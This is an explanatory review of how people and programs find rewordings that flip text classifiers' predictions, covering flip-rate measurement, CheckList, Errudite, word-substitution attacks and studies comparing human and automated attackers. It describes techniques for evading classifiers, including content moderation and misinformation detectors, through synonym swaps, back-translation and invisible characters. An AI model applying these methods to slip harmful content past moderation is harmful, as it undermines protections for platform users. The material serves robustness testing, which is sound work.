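# Finding high-impact failures in text classifiers: why experts struggle by hand and what tools change

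## What counts as a high-impact failure in a classifier

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. A sentiment classifier marks a film review as positive or negative, a spam filter separates unwanted email from wanted email, and a content moderation model separates harmful posts from acceptable ones. Developers usually train a classifier on many texts that people have labelled. A general-purpose large language model can also classify text by following written instructions.

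Some classifiers change their answer when a person rewords a text without changing its meaning. A flip is a change of answer after an edit, from correct to incorrect unless stated otherwise. Many flips affect only one sentence. A high-impact failure is a kind of rewording that causes flips across many texts, such as a switch from American to British spelling.

### Why a good test score can hide the problem

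Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled texts kept out of training. The score is useful, but it depends on where the texts came from. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) point out in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* that developers usually gather test data in the same way as training data. Developers therefore overestimate how well the model will handle text from people who write differently.

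In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) describe the mechanism as "systematic gaps" that the training and test sets share. In one of their examples, the task is to say whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs labeled "implies" in either set, so a model can learn to treat "cat" as a sign of the other labels and still score well.

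Gardner and colleagues edited 488 film reviews by hand, making small changes to reverse the opinion each expressed. The accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model at the time, fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited reviews. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. Unlike a rewording, these edits change the correct label, so the model's prediction should change too. The original test set did not reveal this weakness because it contained few near-copies of reviews, whether reworded or edited to reverse the opinion.

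Accuracy can mislead even when the test includes reworded text, because newly correct predictions can offset new errors. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) had two small language models paraphrase 5,000 customer reviews and ran two sentiment classifiers on both versions. Accuracy rose in three of the four combinations, by up to 5.8 percentage points, yet between 11.5% and 17.7% of the paraphrases received a different label from the original. The study is small, and it relied on instructing the language models to preserve sentiment, so some labels may have changed because the paraphrase changed the review's sentiment.

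Some models are much more sensitive to wording than others. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of two small open models by 6 to 10 points. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found no detectable effect on two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had to find the faulty step in a record of reasoning. After another model reworded that step in 285 records, their accuracy moved by 1.4 and 0.35 points, well within the margin of error. Some answers could still have flipped from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, leaving the average steady.

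### Querying a black box

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines query access as the ability to submit inputs to a model and receive its predictions, as labels alone or with confidence scores. A tester who has query access but knows nothing else about the model has black-box access. In the white-box case, the tester also knows the training data and the model's internal design.

People who rent a classifier over the internet usually have to test it as a black box. They type a sentence, note the label, change a word and try again. A confidence score helps, since a drop from 95% to 60% suggests that the last edit brought the label closer to changing. If the classifier returns only a label, testers can't tell whether an edit helped until the label changes.

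A language model receives instructions as well as the text to be classified, and the wording of those instructions can also affect its labels. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a Gemini model sorted 1,000 work tasks by whether automation could affect them. With three reworded versions of the instructions, its labels matched its earlier ones 84% to 89% of the time. A fair test of rewording therefore keeps the instructions fixed and edits only the text to be classified.

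The other complication is that a model can randomly give different answers to the same question. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, took about 99,000 tests that three language models had failed and ran each one nine more times. The models failed 28% of these tests on all ten runs and 62% on at least six. A single flip from such a model may be chance, and repeating the query is the simplest way to check.

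### Why text has no invisible edits

Research on this kind of failure began with images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed an image classifier's answer by shifting a picture's pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. The two pictures look the same to a person, so the edit clearly did not alter the content.

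Text does not allow this. A sentence is a string of separate words, and there is no word a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) adds that the distance between two images is straightforward to measure, while for two sentences it is unclear what to measure at all. Counting changed words does not settle the matter: adding "not" changes one word and reverses the claim. (Computer encoding provides a partial exception. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, disrupted language systems with characters that do not display and letters that merely look alike, which alters the stored text and leaves the visible wording as it was.)

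Every edit to a text needs a check for meaning. An edit is meaning-preserving if human readers judge that the text still says the same thing and should keep its label. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) shows that an edit can meet one of these conditions without the other. The paper describes a program that replaced words in film reviews with near-synonyms until a sentiment classifier's output changed. In one negative review, the program changed "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters", along with a few similar swaps, and the classifier labelled the result positive.

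Twenty volunteers then labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also rated how much each altered review differed from its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues consider that difference small, but it is near the middle of the scale, which suggests that many of the edits preserved the sentiment better than the meaning.

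Whether an edit should change a model's output also depends on the task. Cho and colleagues note that replacing "highest" with "tallest" in a question about buildings should not change the answer, whereas changing "great" to "superb" in a review may properly raise a sentiment score. Across their tests, about 561,000 in all, the three language models broke the expected relation between the answers before and after an edit 18% of the time. When the researchers inspected more than 900 of these apparent failures by hand, only 62% were real. The most common cause of a false alarm was a faulty edit, such as a "misspelling" that turned "capital" into "apitpul".

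### A failure on one input and a rule that causes many

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between a single text with a meaning-preserving edit that changes the classifier's answer and a rule, which is a search-and-replace instruction that applies to every text it matches. In their notation, the rule (movie→film) replaces "movie" with "film" in every review that contains it, so "Great movie!" becomes "Great film!"

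Alzantot and colleagues took a classifier with 90% test accuracy and sampled 1,000 reviews that it had labelled correctly. By replacing words, they got it to change its label on 97% of them. Their program ran a new search for each review and could replace up to a fifth of the words with whatever worked on that text. The result is strong evidence that the classifier is fragile on almost all reviews, but it does not identify a single wording pattern that a developer could fix or that a user might happen to write.

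A rule has to make the same edit every time, so its success rate is far lower. Each rule that Ribeiro and colleagues report for real models flips roughly 1% to 4% of correct predictions. Images are again easier to fool. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single faint pattern that changed one classifier's label on 93.3% of the images in a standard validation set. This share, which they call the "fooling ratio", counts every label change, even when the original label was wrong.

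### Measuring a rule by its flip rate

The flip rate of a rule is the share of originally correct predictions that the rule turns into mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues count these directly. It helps to split the figure into three parts, because a rule can fall short in three different ways:

flip rate = coverage × validity × fragility

Coverage is the share of inputs to which the rule applies. Validity is the share of the resulting edits that preserve meaning. Replacing "film" with "movie" usually preserves meaning in reviews, but it turns "a film of dust" into nonsense, which lowers the rule's validity. Fragility is the share of valid edits that flip the prediction.

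Take an invented example, with 1,000 texts that a classifier labels correctly and two rules to compare.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts the rule applies to | 300 | 5 |
| Coverage | 30% | 0.5% |
| Edits that keep the meaning | 290 | 5 |
| Validity | 96.7% | 100% |
| Valid edits that flip the prediction | 20 | 5 |
| Fragility | 6.9% | 100% |
| Flip rate | 2% | 0.5% |

Rule A causes four times as many mistakes as Rule B, but Rule B is easier to notice because it changes the classifier's answer every time. A person who tried Rule B on three sentences would see three changed answers and think it a serious fault. Rule A would probably seem ineffective, because about 93 of every 100 valid edits leave the answer unchanged. The ten edits in which Rule A changed the meaning are not counted, whatever the classifier answered, because a different answer may be correct once the meaning has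 changed.

Flip rate is a share of the correct predictions, so it differs from the drop in accuracy. If the 1,000 correct predictions came from a test set of 1,250 texts, the classifier's accuracy was 80%. Rule A's 20 flips would then lower accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, minus any gain from wrong predictions the rule corrected.

### Why the rates of several rules do not add up

Testers usually end up with a set of rules, and two rules can flip the same prediction. Suppose a third rule, Rule C, flips 15 of the 1,000 predictions, including 12 of the 20 that Rule A flips. Adding the rates for A and C gives 3.5%, but together they flip only 23 predictions, or 2.3%.

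The flip rate of a set of rules is the share of correct predictions that at least one of its rules flips, with each rule applied separately to the original text. A rule with a lower flip rate can therefore be the better one to add to a set. Rule C has three times the flip rate of Rule B, but it adds only three new texts to Rule A's total. If Rule B's five texts are all new, A and B together reach a flip rate of 2.5%, which is higher than that of A and C.

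Ribeiro and colleagues build the same idea into their method and call it "non-redundancy". Their scoring formula counts each text once, using whichever rule gives the best-quality flip on it, so a rule that only repeats another rule's flips adds nothing to the score.

### What flip rate means for a decision to deploy

An isolated failure is little help in deciding whether to put a classifier into service. Any large model will have some, and correcting its error on one sentence is little guide to how it will handle the next. With a failure that affects many inputs, it is possible to make a rough forecast of the errors. If a service correctly labeled 100,000 messages a day and all its users adopted the wording that Rule A produces, about 2,000 of those labels would become wrong. The errors would also affect the same people every day, such as everyone who writes "colour". Ribeiro and colleagues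 found four rules that together flipped more than 10% of a model's predictions, which they call "of critical concern" for a model headed to production.

The forecast depends on how people write. Coverage measures how often the original wording appears in the test data, but it doesn't indicate how many users prefer the alternative wording. A rule with a high flip rate may describe a phrasing that hardly anyone uses.

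Flip rate also treats every mistake as equally bad. Shroff gives the example of a tool that screens patients' messages before a therapy session and flags patients in distress. If Rule B's five flips were all messages from distressed patients that the tool missed, while Rule A's twenty were calm messages that it sent to a nurse for review, Rule B should be repaired first. It helps to count false alarms and misses separately, as *Safety-Flag* (2026) does for content moderators. On one of its benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged 12% of the acceptable items and missed 47% of those it should have flagged, a difference that a single error rate would hide.

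## How people search for weak spots by hand, and why they miss the wide ones

People who search for harmful rewordings by hand usually work in six steps. They read some of the classifier's errors, guess a cause, edit a text to test the guess, and query the model. If the answer flips, they turn the edit into a rule and check the rule on other texts. Any step can go wrong, and most of the mistakes make narrow failures easier to find than wide ones.

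### Six steps and their weak points

Reading through a model's errors is slow, so people read few of them. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers in which researchers examined a sample of a model's mistakes by hand. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors, averaged about 85, and often covered less than 5% of the total. A type of error that accounted for 1% of all mistakes would turn up about once in an average sample, too rarely to suggest a pattern.

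A list of errors is also a poor place to look for flips, because it contains only texts that the classifier gets wrong, and a flip starts from a text that it gets right. The list can't reveal the problem unless the test set happens to include the alternative wording.

Guessing the cause of an error is hard because one error can have several explanations. Wu and colleagues describe a model that answers questions about a passage of text. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it named John Debney, who had arranged the theme in 1996, instead of Murray Gold. Debney's name may have distracted the model, or the model may have failed to combine information from two sentences. Researchers may settle on the first explanation that occurs to them, and they discover that it is wrong only if they remove the supposed cause and the answer stays the same.

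When testers edit a text to change its sentiment label, they can change its meaning without noticing. The easiest edit is to weaken the words that carry the opinion, but then the new label may be correct. Testers can miss this because they have just read the original and know what the edited text is supposed to say. The problem appears when other people read only the edited version and disagree about its sentiment.

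Each query shows how the classifier labels one text. If an edit does not change the label, the tester has little reason to try it on other texts, even if it would flip many of their labels.

To turn a successful edit into a rule, the tester must decide how much of the surrounding text to include. Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) give the example of changing "What color is it?", a question about a picture, to "Which color is it?". The rule (What→Which) is too broad, because it also produces "Which is he doing?". The rule (What color→Which color) is safe but applies only to questions about color. A better rule replaces "What" with "Which" before any noun, but writing it requires part-of-speech tags, which mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on. When Ribeiro and colleagues asked experts to write rules, only half tried these tags for questions about pictures, and 36% did for film reviews.

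Finally, the tester should apply the rule to every text it matches, read the results and count the flips. People who skip this step judge a rule by the few examples they built it from, which can make a narrow rule like Rule B in the earlier example look important.

### How practitioners say they look for failures

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models. Twelve begin with informal "vibe checks", trying some inputs and judging whether the output feels right. Only three could explain at all clearly what they do during these checks. Some practitioners struggled to imagine what users would ask, or tested only cases where they expected the product to work.

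One participant, who was testing a writing assistant, was more methodical. She ran the same kind of prompt for many fictional characters and scored each result out of ten in a spreadsheet. This is closer to checking a rule, because she kept the kind of prompt fixed and varied the character, although the scores still depended on her impression.

Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning their results into improvements. Their products combined a prompt, a model and often a document search, and any of these could cause a bad answer. One asked, "Which dials do I change?" A single classifier has fewer parts, so the difficulty should be smaller, but it still arises when the tester has to guess a cause.

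Van der Maden and colleagues defend informal checks as a reasonable response to models whose output often has no single correct answer, and they want researchers to support the practice rather than replace it. Their argument works well for qualities such as tone but is weaker for a classifier with fixed labels, where a tester can count how often the label flips. The practice is also common in large companies. They cite a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing.

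Red-teamers deliberately look for inputs on which a system fails. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused collections of attack prompts for language models. Twenty of them saw the task as exploring an enormous space of possible prompts. Four warned that a large collection can be repetitive, with many prompts that may differ by only a few words. One of the four complained that many attacks "only capture narrow behaviors". Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews reflect research better than testing inside companies.

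The machine learning practitioners interviewed for *Angler* (2023) had several ways of deciding where to look for weak spots. Some looked at usage data, such as how often people rejected a suggested word. Others relied on experience with similar models, previously reported failures, or brainstorming. Experience and past reports lead mostly to familiar kinds of failure. To find unfamiliar ones, some teams compared what users typed with the training data and looked for gaps.

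### CheckList: a grid of abilities and tests

CheckList gives testers a list of things to try. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea from black-box testing in software engineering. The method is a grid. Each row is a language ability that the model needs, such as handling negation, and each column is a type of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels.
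- An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the prediction unchanged, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the prediction in a known direction, if at all. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline, for example, should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

This is part of the grid for Google's sentiment analysis service as of November 2019. Each figure is the share of test cases the service failed.

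| Ability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names of people and places | 0.0% | 20.8% | n/a |
| Negation | 76.4% | n/a | n/a |

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest seven more rows: synonyms and antonyms, typing errors, fairness, the order of events, pronouns, who did what to whom, and logical consistency. They expect users to add others that suit their task.

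The negation figure comes from a template, "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", whose slots the tester fills from lists. With "didn't" and "can't say I" in the first slot, "love" and "like" in the second, and "food", "flight" and "service" in the third, the template produces 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". The correct label for all 12 is negative. Variety matters because a model may classify sentences with "didn't" correctly but misclassify those with "can't say I". A tester who runs out of words can leave a slot blank and have a language model suggest some.

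Such tests can reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy scores. A BERT model correctly labelled 91.5% of the test sentences containing a negation, but failed 84.8% of the tests built like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

Invariance tests are the part of CheckList that looks for flips, and some of them exposed wide failures. Adding a random web address or user name to a tweet changed 24.8% of the predictions from Amazon's service. The researchers counted every change of prediction that came with a shift of more than 0.1 in the model's probability, and the tweets had no labels, so this figure is not a flip rate.

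To test whether the grid helps people, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 participants with at least intermediate experience in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities. Each had two hours, including instructions, to find faults in a BERT model that decides whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. Six people worked unaided, six received short descriptions of the abilities, and six received both the descriptions and the template tool. The table gives the averages.

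| | Unaided | With list of abilities | With list and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults rated worth fixing, or worse | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came with the list. People who had it covered more than twice as many abilities and found two and a half times as many faults. Those without it tested only typing errors, vocabulary, synonyms and, in a few cases, who did what to whom. Adding templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but raised the number of faults found by less than one per person, which is smaller than the variation among people who had only the list. Templates may still help with some faults. Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that people without them often tested the right ability but missed the fault because their examples were too similar.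 All participants could have written code to generate examples, but only one of the six unaided testers did, for a single test.

The study is small, and participants rated the severity of their own findings, although a second rater who had written no tests gave nearly identical totals. A more important limit is that Ribeiro and colleagues, to save time, asked only for minimum functionality tests, so nobody was looking for rewordings that should leave the answer unchanged. The results show that unaided testers think of too few kinds of test, but not how many flips the grid would have helped them find.

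CheckList also helped people who knew their model well. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment service came up with roughly 30 tests, and the researchers helped them run about 20. The team already had its own benchmarks for negation and emojis, and customers had been reporting faults for years, but the session still revealed many faults the team hadn't known about. Some of the team's ideas were new to the researchers, such as testing hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation like "I wish it was good". There was no comparison session, so some of these results may be due to five hours of concentrated attention rather than CheckList.

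### Errudite: testing a guess on all the data

CheckList helps people decide what to test, but a tester can still be wrong about why a model fails. Wu and colleagues built Errudite, an interactive program, to check such explanations. The user describes a group of texts with a precise query, such as "questions longer than 20 words" instead of "long questions". The program then finds every matching text, including those the model handled correctly, and can apply the same edit to all of them.

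Ten people with experience of question-answering models tried it on BiDAF, a model that answers a question by selecting words from a passage. Four of them suspected that BiDAF was good at recognising what kind of answer a question needed, such as a number, but often picked the wrong item of that kind. Wu and colleagues examined a general version of this idea and found 192 errors that fitted it, or 5.7% of the model's mistakes, which seems to support the idea.

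However, distracting items in the passage made almost no difference overall to how often BiDAF was right. When the right answer was a name, a date or something similar, BiDAF got it exactly right 80% of the time. When the passage also contained other items of the same kind, it got the answer exactly right 79% of the time.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrongly chosen words in all 192 passages with a meaningless symbol. The model switched to the correct answer in 48% of cases and to a different wrong answer in 29%. In the remaining 23%, it still selected the same place, which now held only the symbol. The distracting words had therefore caused many of these errors, even though distraction was not a widespread weakness. Someone who read only the errors would have found a real cause but badly overestimated its importance.

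Errudite also showed how vague handmade categories can be. Participants wrote queries to reproduce "imprecise answer boundaries", a category from an earlier paper. One counted answers that were off by at most two words at either end, while another required a high overlap with the right answer. Their groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors, yet the participants rated their confidence in having matched the original category at 4.8 out of 5.

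Every participant learned something about BiDAF in the 90-minute session, averaging 2.1 findings each, but Wu and colleagues did not compare them with people using other methods. *iSEA* (2022), which describes a later tool, points out that Errudite's users must have a hypothesis before they can write a query. Errudite therefore helps users reject bad hypotheses more than it helps them find good ones.

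### The words people choose to change

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recorded in detail how people edit text to fool a classifier. They asked 43 crowdworkers to flip a sentiment classifier's label on film reviews by replacing individual words while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. The interface showed the model's confidence after each round of edits and highlighted the words that most affected its prediction.

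Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, later compared these edits with those of four attack programs. They kept only the edited reviews whose sentiment other readers judged unchanged.

People chose more common substitutes than the programs did. On average, the original word appeared about 1.8 times as often in the model's training data as the person's substitute. For the programs, the ratio ranged from about 4.5 to 12. They made swaps such as "annoying" to "galling". People's substitutes were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of three of the programs, and about as close as those of the fourth.

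Sentiment words made up 22.9% of the words that people replaced and 16.5% to 21.8% of those that the four programs replaced. Only the largest of these gaps was statistically significant. The contrast is clearer in the substitutes. Sentiment words made up 20.7% of the substitutes people chose, compared with 4.3% to 14.3% for three of the programs, though the fourth matched the human figure.

The model's confidence changed most in the first few rounds of edits and much less after the sixth. The researchers did not establish why. People may use their best ideas first, or the remaining words may affect the model's confidence less.

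These habits suit flipping the prediction for a single review, but they may make wide failures harder to find. In the 2018 study, two of the rules that flipped the most sentiment predictions replaced "is" with "was" and "movie" with "film". None of these words expresses an opinion, and a tester looking for the words that matter most to a review would probably pass over them. This can only be part of the explanation, since more than three quarters of the words that people replaced carried no sentiment either. The evidence also comes from just 170 reviews and an interface that may have steered people towards certain words.

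### Why the wide failures stay hidden

The best-measured obstacle is the need to preserve meaning. When the crowdworkers in the 2021 experiment could replace words freely, they flipped the label on 86% of the reviews. When they had to keep the meaning and grammar, the figure fell to 49%. Even then, other readers agreed with the original sentiment in only 58% of the flipped reviews, compared with 90% of those that had not flipped. Knowledge of the field did not help, as researchers in language processing flipped even fewer labels than the crowdworkers. Preserving meaning is probably hard because a fairly accurate classifier responds to many of the same words as a human reader, so edits that change the classifier's label often change the reader's judgment too.

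People's edits can also be hard to reuse. When Ribeiro and colleagues had crowdworkers freely reword sentences from film reviews, the average edit changed 43 characters, compared with 9 for the researchers' program. One person flipped a prediction by changing "Also great directing and photography." to "Photography and directing were on point." This is a good paraphrase, but it does not suggest a search-and-replace rule that would work on other reviews. The idea that larger edits make it harder for people to write rules is an inference from these measurements.

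Testing one text at a time also makes wide weak spots easier to miss. Rule A in the earlier example flipped 6.9% of valid edits. A tester who tried it on seven random texts, roughly the number of examples per test that unaided participants wrote in the CheckList study, would have a 61% chance of seeing no flips. The tester would need 42 texts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and many more to estimate the rate.

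Slow counting cannot be the whole explanation, because even quick counts help only after someone has thought of a good rule. In the 2018 study, the experts' interface immediately counted the mistakes each of their rules caused across the validation data, yet their rules flipped only about 3% of correct predictions.

People produce candidates slowly. The unaided testers in the CheckList study wrote about six tests in two hours, and the crowdworkers in the 2021 experiment spent an average of 111 minutes on four reviews, though their times varied widely. The work can be slow even when people don't have to write anything. *fAIlureNotes* (2023) asked designers to find realistic pictures that would make an image model fail, and each designer tried three to ten in 20 to 30 minutes.

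Testers also tend to stay close to ideas they have already had. In *Beyond Testers' Biases*, Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) asked 20 graduate students to test how well ChatGPT could identify a text's stance on feminism and on climate change. Each student tested one subject with a tool that suggested topics and the other without it. Without the tool, students increasingly returned to topics similar to ones they had already identified. They identified 58% more topics with it, in 48% more distinct groups. The suggestions also steered students' choices, since those who saw them rarely explored topics such as science and technology that others had thought of unprompted.

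This is good evidence that testers' ideas cluster, but weaker evidence that clustering makes them miss failures. The students found about 11 failing tests each whether or not they had the topic suggestions. Yang and colleagues expect the wider range of topics to help in longer sessions, which they did not run. Even without the topic tool, a language model suggested individual test cases to the students, so people working without a model might behave differently.

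Testers may miss wide failures because the cause often lies in training data they have never seen, though this is the hardest explanation to test. The picture-question model in the 2018 study had trained on questions beginning with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" and "How", but never "Which". Replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun flipped 3.9% of its correct answers. Ribeiro and colleagues also suspect that the model made mistakes on "colour" because its training data was mostly American. The experts who searched for rules saw examples from the validation data, where "Which" was probably just as rare, so they had little evidence of the gap.

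Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately. They also did not test whether seeing the training data would have helped the experts. A follow-up study could check this by letting half of the testers search the training data and comparing the flip rates of the rules each half wrote.

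## People and algorithms compared on single inputs

Experts may write weak rules because they are bad at rewording text, or because they reword well but struggle to find an edit that works on many texts. An easier task helps separate these explanations. The tester gets one text that the classifier labels correctly and tries to flip the prediction without changing the meaning. The tester doesn't have to write a rule that works on other texts.

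### Ten attempts at one sentence

Ribeiro and colleagues gave people this task in the 2018 study where they also asked experts for rules. They used two models, one that answered multiple-choice questions about pictures and one that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For each model, they randomly sampled 100 inputs that it had answered correctly.

Three crowdworkers worked separately on each input. Each could try ten rewordings, and the interface showed straight away whether the prediction had changed. The worker then chose the version closest in meaning to the original.

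A program reworded the same inputs by translating them into Portuguese and French and back into English. It used the translation models' probabilities to score how close each version was to the original, and selected the highest-scoring version that flipped the prediction. It could keep trying versions until their scores fell too low, rather than stopping after ten attempts.

In a third condition, the program wrote the edits, and crowdworkers picked the one closest in meaning to the original from its five highest-scoring flips.

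A flip counted as a success only if it preserved the meaning. At least ten other crowdworkers rated how close each result was in meaning to the original, from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning), and the median rating had to be 4 or higher. For each task, three workers tried each of 100 inputs, which gave 300 comparisons between a person and the program.

| | Picture questions | Review sentences |
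|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 54 | 31 |
| Only the person succeeded | 47 | 45 |
| Only the program succeeded | 54 | 47 |
| Neither succeeded | 145 | 177 |

The success rates come from adding the rows. On picture questions, people succeeded in 101 comparisons (54 + 47), or 34%, and the program in 108 (54 + 54), or 36%. On review sentences, people succeeded in 76 (31 + 45), or 25%, and the program in 78 (31 + 47), or 26%. These gaps are too small to show that either was better, especially as the 300 comparisons cover only 100 different inputs.

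People did better when they chose from the program's five top-ranked rewordings. They succeeded in 135 comparisons on picture questions (45%) and 99 on review sentences (33%), matching the totals in Ribeiro and colleagues' conference slides. The program's scoring made mistakes, so its top-ranked rewording did not always preserve the meaning, but the five often included a good one. Crowdworkers were better than the program at recognising a faithful rewording, and better at recognising one than at writing one that also flipped the prediction.

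On picture questions, the assisted choice succeeded in 135 comparisons and the unaided person in 101. These totals include 63 comparisons in which both succeeded. Leaving those out overstates the gain, because the lead becomes 72 to 38, or nearly two to one.

### Different edits on different inputs

People and the program had similar success rates but differed in which inputs they could flip. In roughly a third of the comparisons, only one of the two succeeded. At least one succeeded on 52% of the picture questions and 41% of the review sentences, well above the rate for either alone.

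Some inputs were easier for both. The person and the program both succeeded in 54 of the comparisons on picture questions and 31 on review sentences, compared with about 36 and 20 if their successes had been unrelated. Even so, the program failed to flip nearly half of the picture questions and more than half of the review sentences that people flipped.

The program was good at finding small changes that flipped predictions, such as turning "Where are the men?" into "Where are the males?" or replacing "What kind of meat" with "What sort of meat". The workers who tried these questions did not find a rewording that worked.

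People could use details from the picture, which the program did not have. For example, one worker expanded "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?" People also rearranged sentences, as in "What is the blue van's location?" for "Where is the blue van?", whereas the program's translation method tended to keep the original structure. On picture questions, people's edits changed an average of 18 characters, compared with 6 for the program's.

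An edit like changing "kind" to "sort" could work on many questions, but one that mentions the shelf suits only one picture. This experiment counts both edits equally because it measures success on one input at a time.

The crowdworkers were not specialists, and each had only a few minutes' worth of attempts at an input. Ribeiro and colleagues do not report how often at least one of the three workers succeeded on an input. That rate would probably be higher than the 34% and 25% for one person working alone, because different people think of different things.

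### Replacing words in film reviews

In the 2021 experiment by Mozes and colleagues, people could only replace individual words, not add, delete or rearrange them. This ruled out many of the edits that people had used successfully in 2018. The classifier, RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), labelled 93.8% of the test reviews correctly.

The workers' success rate fell from 86% to 49% when they had to keep the meaning and write naturally. Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the drop, since everyone did the unrestricted task first. Tiredness may have contributed, because workers had completed 12 other pieces of writing or editing before they began the restricted task.

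Four programs then attacked the same 170 reviews from the restricted task:

- TextFooler begins with the words that most affect the prediction and replaces them with words of similar meaning and the same part of speech.
- BAE uses BERT to suggest words that fit the surrounding sentence.
- Genetic is a faster version of the program by Alzantot and colleagues, which combines and improves successive sets of edits.
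- SememePSO chooses substitutes that share basic units of meaning with the original word.

A separate group of people rated the sentiment of the edited reviews. The third column of figures below is the product of the first two and estimates how often each attacker flipped the label while keeping the sentiment. It is approximate because the researchers left out reviews whose average rating fell exactly between positive and negative.

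| | Label flipped | Flips that kept the sentiment | Flipped and kept the sentiment | Average queries per valid flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| Genetic | 38% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

People flipped more labels than Genetic or BAE, but many of their edits also changed the sentiment. Once this is accounted for, people did slightly worse than Genetic and BAE and much worse than the other two programs.

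Mozes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people and programs produce edits of similar quality. They base this mainly on how natural the edited reviews sounded. Among the flips that kept the sentiment, people's edits did not make the reviews sound statistically significantly less natural than any program's did. An automatic grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 35% of the reviews edited by people, compared with 22% for SememePSO, 57% for TextFooler and 92% for BAE.

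That conclusion is reasonable for the flips that passed the sentiment check, but fewer of the human flips passed. The combined rate better shows how often an attacker can produce a usable flip, and TextFooler's was about three times as high as people's.

However, an edit can keep the sentiment of a review while changing its meaning. One reviewer recommended a film to anyone who had trouble sleeping and called it "one of the dullest movies" they had seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" and flipped the label. The edit passed the check because the rest of the review made the reviewer's opinion clear, and readers still considered it very negative. The 93% figure for TextFooler therefore probably overstates how many of its flips were faithful rewordings, and the same doubt applies to automatic edits more widely.

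The human figure may also be a poor guide to what people can do. Workers received a flat fee of $12.40 for a job that the researchers expected to take less than an hour, but the restricted task alone took an average of 111 minutes, so some may have had little reason to keep looking for better words. Mozes and colleagues add in their 2022 follow-up that they do not know how well the workers knew English or how much experience they had with similar tasks.

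Mozes and colleagues also give no figure for how far the language-processing researchers fell behind the crowdworkers, so it is impossible to tell whether the difference was large or could have been due to chance.

### How many queries each attacker needs

People needed far fewer queries than the programs did. A valid flip took people an average of 11 queries, compared with 293 for BAE and about 141,000 for SememePSO. This matters when each query costs money or the service limits how many a user can send.

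Mozes and colleagues warn that this comparison could mislead. People flipped few labels partly because nobody can try thousands of edits on a single review. The programs could, which helped the best of them flip almost every label. The researchers suggest limiting the programs to the same number of attempts as people to see how many labels they would still flip.

The query count for people also leaves out the queries used to highlight the most influential words in the interface. The software found these words by replacing each word in turn with a meaningless token and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence. This takes about 200 queries for a 200-word review, enough to bring the human total close to BAE's. The highlighting may have helped, since people flipped more labels on reviews where they replaced more influential words. But the correlation was modest (0.26), and the researchers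 could not tell whether workers had relied on the highlighting or chosen those words themselves.

Later researchers have tested programs under tighter query limits. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) point out that a social media platform would block someone who submitted thousands of versions of a post. They estimate that platforms accept 10 to 100 posts a day from one user, and they gave each program 50 queries in their main tests.

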